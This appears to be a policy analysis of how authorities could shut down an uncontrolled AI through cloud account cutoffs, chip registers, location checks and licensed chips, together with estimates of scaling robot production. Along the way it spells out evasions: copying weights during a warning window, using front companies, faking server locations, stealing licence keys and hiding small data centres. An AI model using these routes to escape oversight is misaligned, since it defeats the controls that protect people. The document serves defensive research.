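The technical part of cutting off access should be quick. Heim and colleagues describe cutting off an account as highly feasible and already widely used, since providers control their hardware physically and through management software. The provider has to stop the machines or disconnect them, because programs already running would continue if it only cancelled the customer's password.

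Finding the AI and deciding to act would take much longer than cutting off its access, and any warning in the meantime could give it time to copy itself elsewhere. Over a connection of one gigabyte per second, it could send 500 GB of weights to another provider in a little over eight minutes. The provider should therefore cut the machines' outside connections first, on all of the customer's accounts at once, and tell the customer afterwards. It could then preserve the disks and traffic records for investigators before switching the machines off.

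This would stop only the copies on that provider's machines. Heim and colleagues judge that providers cannot yet cut off a particular model, as opposed to a particular account, without looking at customers' code or data, so other providers could not recognise the same model on their own servers. Investigators would have to use other leads, such as traffic records, which might show where the machines had recently sent very large files, and payment records, which might lead to other accounts. If investigators knew of several accounts, they should close them all at the same time, since closing one would warn the copies on the others.

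Copies on computers that the AI owned or had hacked would keep running. They might lose most of their computing power, but they could use whatever money and accomplices remained to rent more. An AI agent that relied on a hosted model would have no such copies and would have to find another host.

### The cost of suspending the wrong customer

Disconnecting a customer without notice is right if the customer is an uncontrolled AI, but it could ruin an innocent company. At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s rent for about $36,000 a day, and a business that depends on them could lose many times that if they were cut off. If the chips run software for hospitals or payment systems, people who have never heard of the customer would suffer too. Providers that expected lawsuits after every mistake would hesitate to disconnect a customer even when the evidence was good.

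Heim and colleagues describe milder measures that a provider could use while it investigates. It could reduce the customer's computing power, slow down its access or stop only the suspicious job. If the provider suspects that the customer is an AI, freezing the account at its present size would be a sensible first response. Existing work could continue, and an innocent customer would lose little by waiting a day or two for more chips while the provider telephoned the person responsible for the account. A freeze would prevent an AI from expanding there but not from copying itself to another provider, so it is suitable only when the evidence is weak.

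Stronger evidence, such as an attack on another company from the rented servers or a director who turns out not to exist, would justify disconnecting the machines at once. Heim and colleagues want customers to have a way to appeal, and a hearing within a few days would limit the harm from a mistake. The machines should stay disconnected until the hearing. If lodging an appeal automatically restored service, an AI could copy itself elsewhere within minutes, and the hearing would come too late to stop it.

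## Keeping track of privately owned chips and data centres

An uncontrolled AI that runs on its own machines has no cloud provider to check its identity, measure its use or close its account. To shut it down, the authorities would need to know that the machines exist and where they are. Governments and chip makers are developing ways to track advanced chips after sale, mainly to find out whether any have gone to China. But a check that only confirms which country a chip is in would not reveal an AI that, for example, worked through a Dutch company and kept its chips in Rotterdam, where the company said they would be.

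### From the factory to the second owner

Most Nvidia accelerators begin in a TSMC factory in Taiwan. Nvidia sells some directly to large customers, some to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through distributors. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, but these usually sell to many small resellers around the world. The final customer may put the servers in its own building or in a colocation centre, which rents out space, electricity and cooling to companies that own their machines. The customer may resell the servers a few years later.

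Each company in this chain could record the serial number of every chip it sells and the buyer's name. The records would need to start at the factory, because diversion can start there too. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

Legal responsibility weakens as chips are resold. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it plans to divert them, although they must ask if they see warning signs. US law also applies to foreign resellers, but American officials usually need another government's help to see the resellers' records or arrest anyone. Avellar and Grunewald therefore give a low rating to tracing chips through export documents, which smugglers can forge. An AI's front company might not need to forge documents, since its purchase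 could be lawful.

### How many chips go astray

Kellerman's newsletter article *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. That would be about 6% of China's computing capacity for inference and 10% for training. Higher estimates put the shares at 30% and 40%, so the true figure is very uncertain.

Individual cases can be very large. US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that an intermediary in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in two years. They alleged that about $510 million of equipment had gone to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million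 of servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Investigators can document only part of this trade. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving along Southeast Asian routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS has since put on its Entity List. The purchases do not prove smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

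Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia calls the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has. That comparison may be fair for China, but an AI needs far less capacity. A base of 758 H100s, the size at which the November 2026 export rule applies, would be about 0.5% of the chips in the 2024 smuggling estimate.

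These figures leave out lawful second-hand sales. A front could buy used servers from a company that was replacing them, and the sale might not appear in any government's records. New chips can also change hands without an export check. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* points out that Chinese firms operating in the United States may buy chips there that they would need a licence to import. An American front for an AI could do the same.

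### Which tools exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control chips by how close each is to being ready for use. "Near-term" means a tool needs engineering but no fundamental research, while "requires R&D" means it seems possible but has no working prototype. Avellar and Grunewald rate how well some of the same tools would work against smuggling.

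| Tool | Stage in late 2026 | Ansari: feasibility | Avellar and Grunewald: effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership register | Proposal | Near-term | Not rated |
| On-site inspection | In use | Currently deployable | High |
| Video inspection | In use in other fields, such as nuclear safeguards | Not rated | Medium |
| Random requests to return a chip | Proposal | Not rated | High |
| Location by signal delay | Prototype, and early commercial software | Near-term in software; requires R&D in hardware | High |
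| Chips that need a renewed licence | Designs | Requires R&D | Not rated |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Meters in use | Currently deployable for rough detection | Not rated |

### An ownership register

A register would list each advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and location. The chip maker would create the entry, and the server maker would add the server's number. Each later seller would name the buyer, and the agency running the register would check the buyer's identity before confirming the transfer. If the seller stayed legally responsible for the chip until the transfer was confirmed, it would have a good reason to report the sale.

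The agency could then add up the chips that one company had bought from several sellers, and inspectors would know what they should find at each site. Starting such a register is feasible because few factories make advanced chips. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen in 2023, even including factories that make some older generations of chip. Following chips through resale is harder. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to run a central register that covers re-exports from third countries, but they doubt that every foreign government would cooperate.

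A chip register would have the same weakness as a register of company owners, since it would list an AI's front instead of the AI. An AI could also gain control of a company that already owned chips, and the entries would stay the same. The register would therefore need to record changes in company control as well as chip sales. It would probably leave out gaming cards, which are too numerous and mostly belong to private individuals. Even an incomplete register would help investigators who already suspected a front, because they could find all the machines registered in its name and seize them together.

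### Inspections and return requests

Inspectors visit a data centre, check a random sample of serial numbers and compare the total with the records. According to the indictment in the March 2026 case against three men linked to Super Micro, the defendants fooled inspectors by filling a site with non-working replica servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company send its representatives' names and credentials in advance, and that inspectors check them on arrival and test whether the machines work. Inspectors can also verify a powered-on chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a label.

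Video inspections cost less than visits in person, but software can now generate a convincing live picture of a server room. Inspectors can test whether the picture is real by asking staff, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack. A visit in person is safer if an AI might be able to produce the false picture as quickly as the inspector gives instructions.

BIS could also ask the owner to send in particular chips. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which leaves little time to fetch them from another country. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing and BIS asked for 20 at random, there would be about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of those was missing. The burden on owners should be small, since technicians already replace chips that develop faults. In a fleet of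 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American research centre, they replaced about 0.45% a year.

An AI whose chips were at their registered address could return them on time and pass every inventory check. Inspectors looking for an AI would therefore need to ask the technicians who gives them instructions. Employees might also come forward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate but not the House, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected after their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A similar reward for exposing an AI's front company could make it harder for the AI to rely on the company's staff, but if the company had no money left to pay a fine, the reward would need another source of funding.

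### Measuring location by signal delay

Location verification can show where a chip is without a visit. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = delay × speed of light ÷ 2.

The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. For a delay of 10 milliseconds, the limit is

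0.010 s × 300,000 km/s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If the round-trip delay to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur is 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server, so it cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away. It is probably much closer than that limit, because signals travel about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum and equipment along the way adds time. A delay of 20 milliseconds would raise the limit to 3,000 km, and the test could not rule out Hainan even if the chip were right beside the server. Landmark servers therefore have to be fairly near the chips, and measurements from several of them narrow the area further.

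An owner can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is if the system uses the speed of light to calculate the chip's maximum distance. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a fast private line could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This would work against a system that assumed ordinary internet speeds, an assumption that gives a more exact position but makes the system less secure.

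Other attacks avoid the physical limit. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements, and someone who extracted a chip's key could put it in another device close to the server. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical peculiarities instead of a key in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests. None of these methods works on a chip that is still in its box, so a smuggler could move chips before anyone installed them.

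Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, also citing Brass and Aarne, gives a much lower figure of under $1 million over several years. Even the higher estimate is small for a company with Nvidia's profits.

Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia offers a commercial one in Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their servers. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use it. The program covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also check sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts.

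The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that location technology can be brittle and that nobody has tested it at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that software checks are easier to fool than checks built into the hardware, but thinks they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. An AI with a few dozen chips would find it easier to fake their locations. If it controlled the servers, it could also uninstall the location-checking software. Missing reports would be suspicious only if the law required every chip to report.

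### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing and the company has not confirmed Foster's account, but its new requirement for overseas customers suggests that at least some tracking is practical.

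The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) notes that this version does not make location tracking compulsory and lets the Commerce Department waive some requirements. The department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be periodic audits instead of signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so a company might have time to move chips before an audit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports this objection.

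Eastland reported that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the same pending defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act. If that bill passes, the Chip Security Act will apply to exported chips and to diversion towards countries such as China. It will not cover an American front company that buys chips in Texas and keeps them there. For a Dutch front company, it would at best create a record of the chips' location that investigators could use later.

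### Chips that need a renewed licence

A licence-dependent chip would contain a circuit that checks for a valid digital licence before the chip does any work. A regulator would sign each licence for a specific chip, covering a set period or amount of computing. The chip would verify the signature and reduce its remaining allowance as it worked. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until the owner obtained another licence. In one scheme Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance.

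Renewable operating licences are the only tool for tracking chips that could stop an AI without anyone finding the building where the chips are kept. The person or company fronting for the AI would have to satisfy the regulator at each renewal, and a chip whose owner was unknown would stop working by default when its licence expired. With 30-day licences, an AI could keep running for up to a month after the regulator decided to refuse renewal.

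Petrie, whose design is among the most detailed, would scatter thousands of small security circuits across a chip, so that an attacker could not defeat them all by disabling one. Each would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits this small have room for protection against attacks that measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Another design puts one larger security processor in a sealed case. This is easier to defend, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

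Ansari thinks even a state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time. An AI without robots would also need skilled people to do that work. It would more likely look for a flaw in the software or attack the office that issues the licences. If it stole the signing key, it could license every chip that accepts that key.

The main security objection is based on the same theft. Whoever controls the licences can turn off other people's computers. A criminal could do this to demand a ransom, or an AI could do it to disable the machines that investigators were using against it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares mandatory chip mechanisms to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s that had built-in access for the authorities and was included in only one commercial phone. Importing countries also have reason to object, since the United States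 could turn off their chips in a dispute. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would make abuse harder, but Ansari has found no detailed design for this.

The objection is much stronger against disabling chips than against tracking them, because a false location report would lead to an unnecessary visit, whereas a false shutdown could stop a hospital's systems. The Chip Security Act avoids this problem by stating that it does not require a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill. *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, by Jacobs, explains that Nvidia's software cannot turn off chips either. But Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

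### Chips already sold

Any new requirement would not cover most chips now in use unless their owners cooperated. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence works on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but supports cryptographic proof of identity only on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 prototype shows that an update could probably add a location check to older chips. Law-abiding companies might install the update in return for technical support, but smugglers and an AI would not.

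Circuits that enforce a licence have to be built into a chip when it is made. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work had begun in 2026, wide use would come between 2031 and 2034. Old chips would still be around then. If only 0.45% a year needed replacing, as in the American research fleet, about 96% would still work after ten years, although chips may fail more often as they age.

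Companies will retire AI chips before they wear out because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. An AI could then buy the old chips cheaply, and better software would let it run more copies of itself on each. Governments could require owners to register old chips before reselling them, or pay for their destruction when large data centres replace them. Buying the chips from a few hundred known operators would be much easier than finding them after several resales.

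### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export advanced American ones, but data centres there do not have to say who their end users are, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a law that would make data centres disclose how many chips they import and how much electricity they use. The government expects to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027. *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that Johari later said the disclosure requirement would cover only chips subject to US export controls. An AI could therefore avoid it by using Huawei accelerators. Colocation centres would also struggle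 to answer detailed questions because they often don't know who ultimately uses the machines in their buildings.

Comparing imports with electricity use could expose a company that imported thousands of chips and never switched them on. Officials would still have to visit to get an exact count, because the same amount of power can run different numbers of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its full rating. One megawatt of chip power could supply about 1,400 H100s or 1,000 B200s at full load, or more of either if they were partly idle.

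### Signs of an undeclared data centre

Inspectors need to look for undeclared sites as well as check declared ones. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting known facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a strong electricity connection and turns almost all of that electricity into heat, which cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building has to remove day and night. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres, and electricity companies can look for customers with high, steady demand.

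The earlier estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server and cooling, gives an idea of how much power use there would be to detect.

| H100s | Electricity demand | Similar to |
|---:|---:|---|
| 8 | 11 kW | A home charger for an electric car |
| 100 | 140 kW | One fast roadside charger |
| 758 | 1.1 MW | A medium-sized factory |
| 30,000 | 42 MW | A large data centre |

Dialogue Earth's *Can Malaysia’s AI data centres go green?* reports that very large commercial data centres use 20 to 100 megawatts. A hidden site of that size would need a major grid connection or its own power station, and somebody would probably ask what it was for. The electricity company would also notice a site using a few megawatts, but could mistake it for a cold store or a bitcoin mine. Below about 1 megawatt, or roughly 700 H100s, the physical signs are probably no longer distinctive. This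 limit is a rough estimate, and it would be lower in a quiet village than on an industrial estate.

Better hardware lets an AI hide more computing below that limit. If a B200 needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the 334 B200s that match 758 H100s would use about 0.7 megawatts instead of 1.1. Better software has a similar effect. If its efficiency tripled every year for four years, Karnofsky's 300,000 workers would need only about 370 H100s, which would use half a megawatt.

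An AI could also spread a larger base across ordinary-looking buildings, but each building would need a lease, an electricity contract and somebody to repair the machines. Investigators might therefore find such a base more easily through the people who maintain it than through the heat it gives off.

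## What it takes to build robots at scale

If an AI used robots instead of hired technicians, fewer people could expose it. But it would need to repair the robots and make more of them. That takes factories, machine tools, components and labour, and at present robot production depends on people at nearly every step.

Industrial robots are mostly mechanical arms that repeat one job, such as welding car bodies, at a fixed place on a production line. Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, so in principle they can use the tools and buildings people already have. A self-sufficient AI would probably need both, along with vehicles and mining machines. Humanoids matter most for jobs that no specialised machine does.

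### The parts of a robot

Each joint of a humanoid has an actuator, which usually combines an electric motor with gears or a screw that turn the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A hand with cable-driven fingers needs 15 or 16 small motors, according to an executive at the Chinese motor maker Jiangsu Leili cited in Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026). Ten million robots with two such hands each would need at least 300 million of these motors.

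| Part | What it does | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Move the joints and fingers | Many firms that also supply appliance and car makers |
| Precision gears and screws | Give the joints strength and accuracy | Fewer specialists, with Japanese firms long in the lead and Chinese rivals growing |
| Rare-earth magnets | Make the motors small and powerful | Mostly firms in China |
| Sensors | Measure position, force, distance and touch | Many car and phone suppliers, though touch sensing is less mature |
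| Batteries | Power the robot away from a socket | The makers of electric-car batteries, mostly in East Asia |
| Chips | Control the joints and run AI models | Many firms for simple chips, very few for the most advanced |
| Machine tools | Cut and grind the metal parts | Specialists in several countries, including China, Japan and Germany |

The most advanced chips depend on a single company, ASML, for lithography machines. No other part in the table seems to depend on one company in this way. Magnets come closest, but the bottleneck is China rather than any one company. China could deny magnets to a factory in Texas, but this would not hinder an AI working through a Chinese company.

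Firms in other industries can also start making robot parts. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describes a maker of heated towel rails that will supply load-bearing joint parts to a North American humanoid company, and a maker of vacuum-cleaner motors that now produces motors for robot hands. Robot parts still brought Leili only 17.84 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or 0.77% of its sales. If Leili devoted a tenth of its business to robots, it could sell about 13 times as many parts at the same prices.

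Batteries are unlikely to hold production back. If each robot carries 2 kilowatt-hours, ten million robots need 20 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as 270,000 electric cars with 75 kilowatt-hours each. Tesla delivered 486,532 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), so 270,000 cars is about seven weeks of its deliveries. Supplying the electricity to run the robots would be harder. At an average of 500 watts each, they would use 5 gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors.

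A large fleet also needs spare parts and somebody to fit them. The Chinese company AgiBot describes supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance as challenges separate from building a working prototype (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

### What factories made in 2026

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier. Its count for the year passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

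The table below compares what companies have delivered with what they or analysts expect. The longer forecast for humanoids comes from IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Infobae and ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) report Tesla's targets, and the industrial figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

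| Robots | Shipped or installed | Forecast or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, all makers | Over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026 | Over 50,000 in 2026 and over 510,000 a year by 2030 |
| UBTECH humanoids | About 1,000 in the first half of 2026 | 5,000 of its Walker S series in 2026 |
| Tesla Optimus | No official figure | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, and eventually a million a year at one plant |
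| Industrial robots | Over 600,000 in 2025 | 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029 |

Even the number of humanoid robots shipped is uncertain. For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100, more than 97% of them from Chinese makers, while IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Part of the gap may exist because some analysts count wheeled robots with arms as humanoids.

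Few of these robots do factory work. By Counterpoint Research's count, over 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Counterpoint had earlier forecast, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027. IT之家 reports that factory and warehouse uses were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter of 2026.

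Humanoids are already fairly cheap. IDC's figures for 2025 are about 18,000 robots and $440 million of revenue (CGTN, 2026), an average of about $24,400 each. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was close to $300 million. If all of it had come from the 9,700 humanoids the company says it shipped, the average would be about $31,000. These averages include many small robots made for shows and classrooms, so a full-size machine fit for heavy work would cost more.

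Industrial robots are far more numerous, with 5 million in use, although their number grew by only 9% in 2025. China installed 354,000 that year, 59% of the world total, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of those. China also exported about $1.7 billion of robot products to 148 countries in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). An AI would therefore not need to build a factory to get a hundred robots. A front company could buy them for about $2.4 million at IDC's average price.

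### Converting car factories

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks robot production could grow very quickly by using existing factories. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, he points out that carmakers produce millions of vehicles a year from components and materials probably similar to those in a robot. A wealthy company with superintelligent AI would therefore buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them. The converted factories would make factory robots, mining and construction robots, self-driving vehicles and the machine tools for further factories.

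Kokotajlo doesn't think the robots themselves would need to be very clever, because an AI in a data centre could control the arms of a machine like Tesla's Optimus as it welds parts and tightens screws. He expects AI to learn this fast and thinks manufacturing so many robots is the harder problem.

Tesla has since made a small conversion of this kind. The last Model S and Model X cars left its plant in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and in October Tesla announced that Optimus production had begun on new lines in the same space. The work took less than six months and did not need a superintelligence to direct it. But Infobae reports that Tesla calls Optimus the hardest product it has ever had to scale up, because humanoids have no supply chain of their own. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that suppliers cannot keep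 up and that the robots' hands break. The first robots from the new lines will gather training data before they do any productive work.

This supports Kokotajlo's claims about buildings and assembly lines more than his claims about components. Lambert reports that Tesla was making several hundred robots a week in September. If that meant 500, output would have to double about every three months to reach Musk's target of 20,000 by the end of 2027.

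### The industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this industrial explosion to begin after AI has started to speed up AI research, and to move more slowly at first. Data about physical work is scarce and expensive to collect, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

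In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and the AI advises each of them, improves the layout of factories and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about ten. The first two gains probably overlap, since workers' productivity depends partly on how well their firm is run. The estimate also assumes people will accept constant instruction from a machine.

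In the second stage, robots replace the workers. No single robot would copy itself. Instead, a whole network of factories would make the parts for the machines that make the parts for more robots. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, the first doubling would take about a year, although at one point in the appendix they say "a few years". They reach the estimate in two ways:

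- US manufacturers own buildings and machines worth about twice the value they add in a year, so they would need about two years to produce their own worth. AI management might cut this by a factor of two to four.
- A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. New factories push this up to between one and two years, and savings on human planning and design bring it back to about one.

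The first method leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers rely on, which an economy without people would also have to expand. The second assumes a robot that can do any manual job. At the 2025 average price of $24,400, the same calculation gives a payback time of five or six weeks, but no buyer of a dancing robot has recovered the price that quickly. The estimate therefore applies only once robots can do useful work.

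Growth would then speed up as experience made robots cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from falling costs in other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years, instead of nine years at a constant growth rate.

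The third stage is very small machines. Small objects are quicker to build than large ones, and small organisms such as bacteria copy themselves faster. Fruit flies, which have brains and behave in fairly complex ways, can double their numbers in days, and rats can in about six weeks. Forethought puts the fastest doubling time that robots might eventually reach at days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also discuss a case for weekly doubling, and Kokotajlo makes a similar argument from grass, which doubles every few weeks. Animals and plants show that physics allows rapid self-copying, but none of them can build a power station or a chip, and nobody knows how to design a machine that can build such things and also copy itself as quickly as a fly.

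### Years to ten million robots

Simpler growth rates give a sense of scale. Suppose that factories make 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint Research forecasts, and that output then doubles every year. The total made after *n* more years is

50,000 × (2^(n+1) − 1).

For *n* = 7, the total is 50,000 × 255, or about 12.8 million, so it passes ten million in 2033. If output doubles every two years instead, growing by a factor of about 1.41 each year, the total passes ten million in 2038.

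| Year | Output, doubling every year | Total made | Output, doubling every two years | Total made |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2028 | 200,000 | 350,000 | 100,000 | 220,000 |
| 2030 | 800,000 | 1.6 million | 200,000 | 560,000 |
| 2033 | 6.4 million | 12.8 million | 570,000 | 1.8 million |
| 2038 | – | – | 3.2 million | 10.8 million |

Both rates have some support. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. IDC's forecast of 510,000 robots a year by 2030 falls between the two columns and implies a doubling roughly every 14 months from 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Omdia, another research firm, expects annual shipments to pass a million by the early 2030s. But sellers and analysts have often been too hopeful about robots, and a few years of rapid growth from a very low base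 don't show that it will last.

The totals also count robots that have stopped working. If each robot lasted two years, the number in use would reach ten million in 2034 with yearly doubling and in 2040 at the slower rate. Excluding robots that no longer work causes only a short delay because most robots in a fast-growing fleet are new.

Ten million robots running day and night could work about as many hours as 30 million people on ordinary shifts. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, so the two figures are of the same order of magnitude. She and Lee disagree about whether the robots could do the same work.

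### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, whereas Lee's median is fifty years and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Their expectations about how fast the number of robots would grow are closer than their timelines. In their conversation, Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from the first fully capable humanoid to 100 million or a billion of them. Starting from 50,000 a year, reaching 100 million robots takes 10 years if production doubles every year and 19 if it doubles every two years. Lee objects that today's humanoids aren't fully capable, so the 10 to 20 years haven't begun. Cotra sees the disagreement in much the same way.

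Lee thinks the hands of current robots are nowhere near human ability. A human hand has many touch sensors and applies just enough force to hold something without crushing it. Walking and dancing are easier for a robot. Cotra suspects that the bigger problem is the robot's "brain", as she thinks it was for self-driving cars, and that better AI could get much more out of existing bodies. Lambert's report on Optimus partly supports both views, since the hands break and the AI fails at unfamiliar tasks. Hands are improving, according to their makers. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that AgiLink, a company spun off from AgiBot, claims to have made over 15,000 dexterous hands and to have a new model with touch sensing over its whole surface. AgiBot has built 20,000 robots, so either many of them have simpler grippers or it also uses other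 hands.

Lee doesn't think perfect hands are essential. With enough cheap and reliable robots, he says, people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

He is more worried about durability. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. He has seen practical problems slow the spread of simpler machines. In about 2020 he wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed close to being everywhere, because they already worked well. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

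This is a strong argument about what businesses will buy, but a weaker one about what an AI would use if it wanted independence more than profit. Lee concedes that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

The tacit knowledge argument concerns skills that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings prevent which faults. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn the rest by reading and experimenting. Her second point is stronger, since the companies that own the knowledge may not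 share it, but trial and error in a chip plant is slow even for a brilliant engineer.

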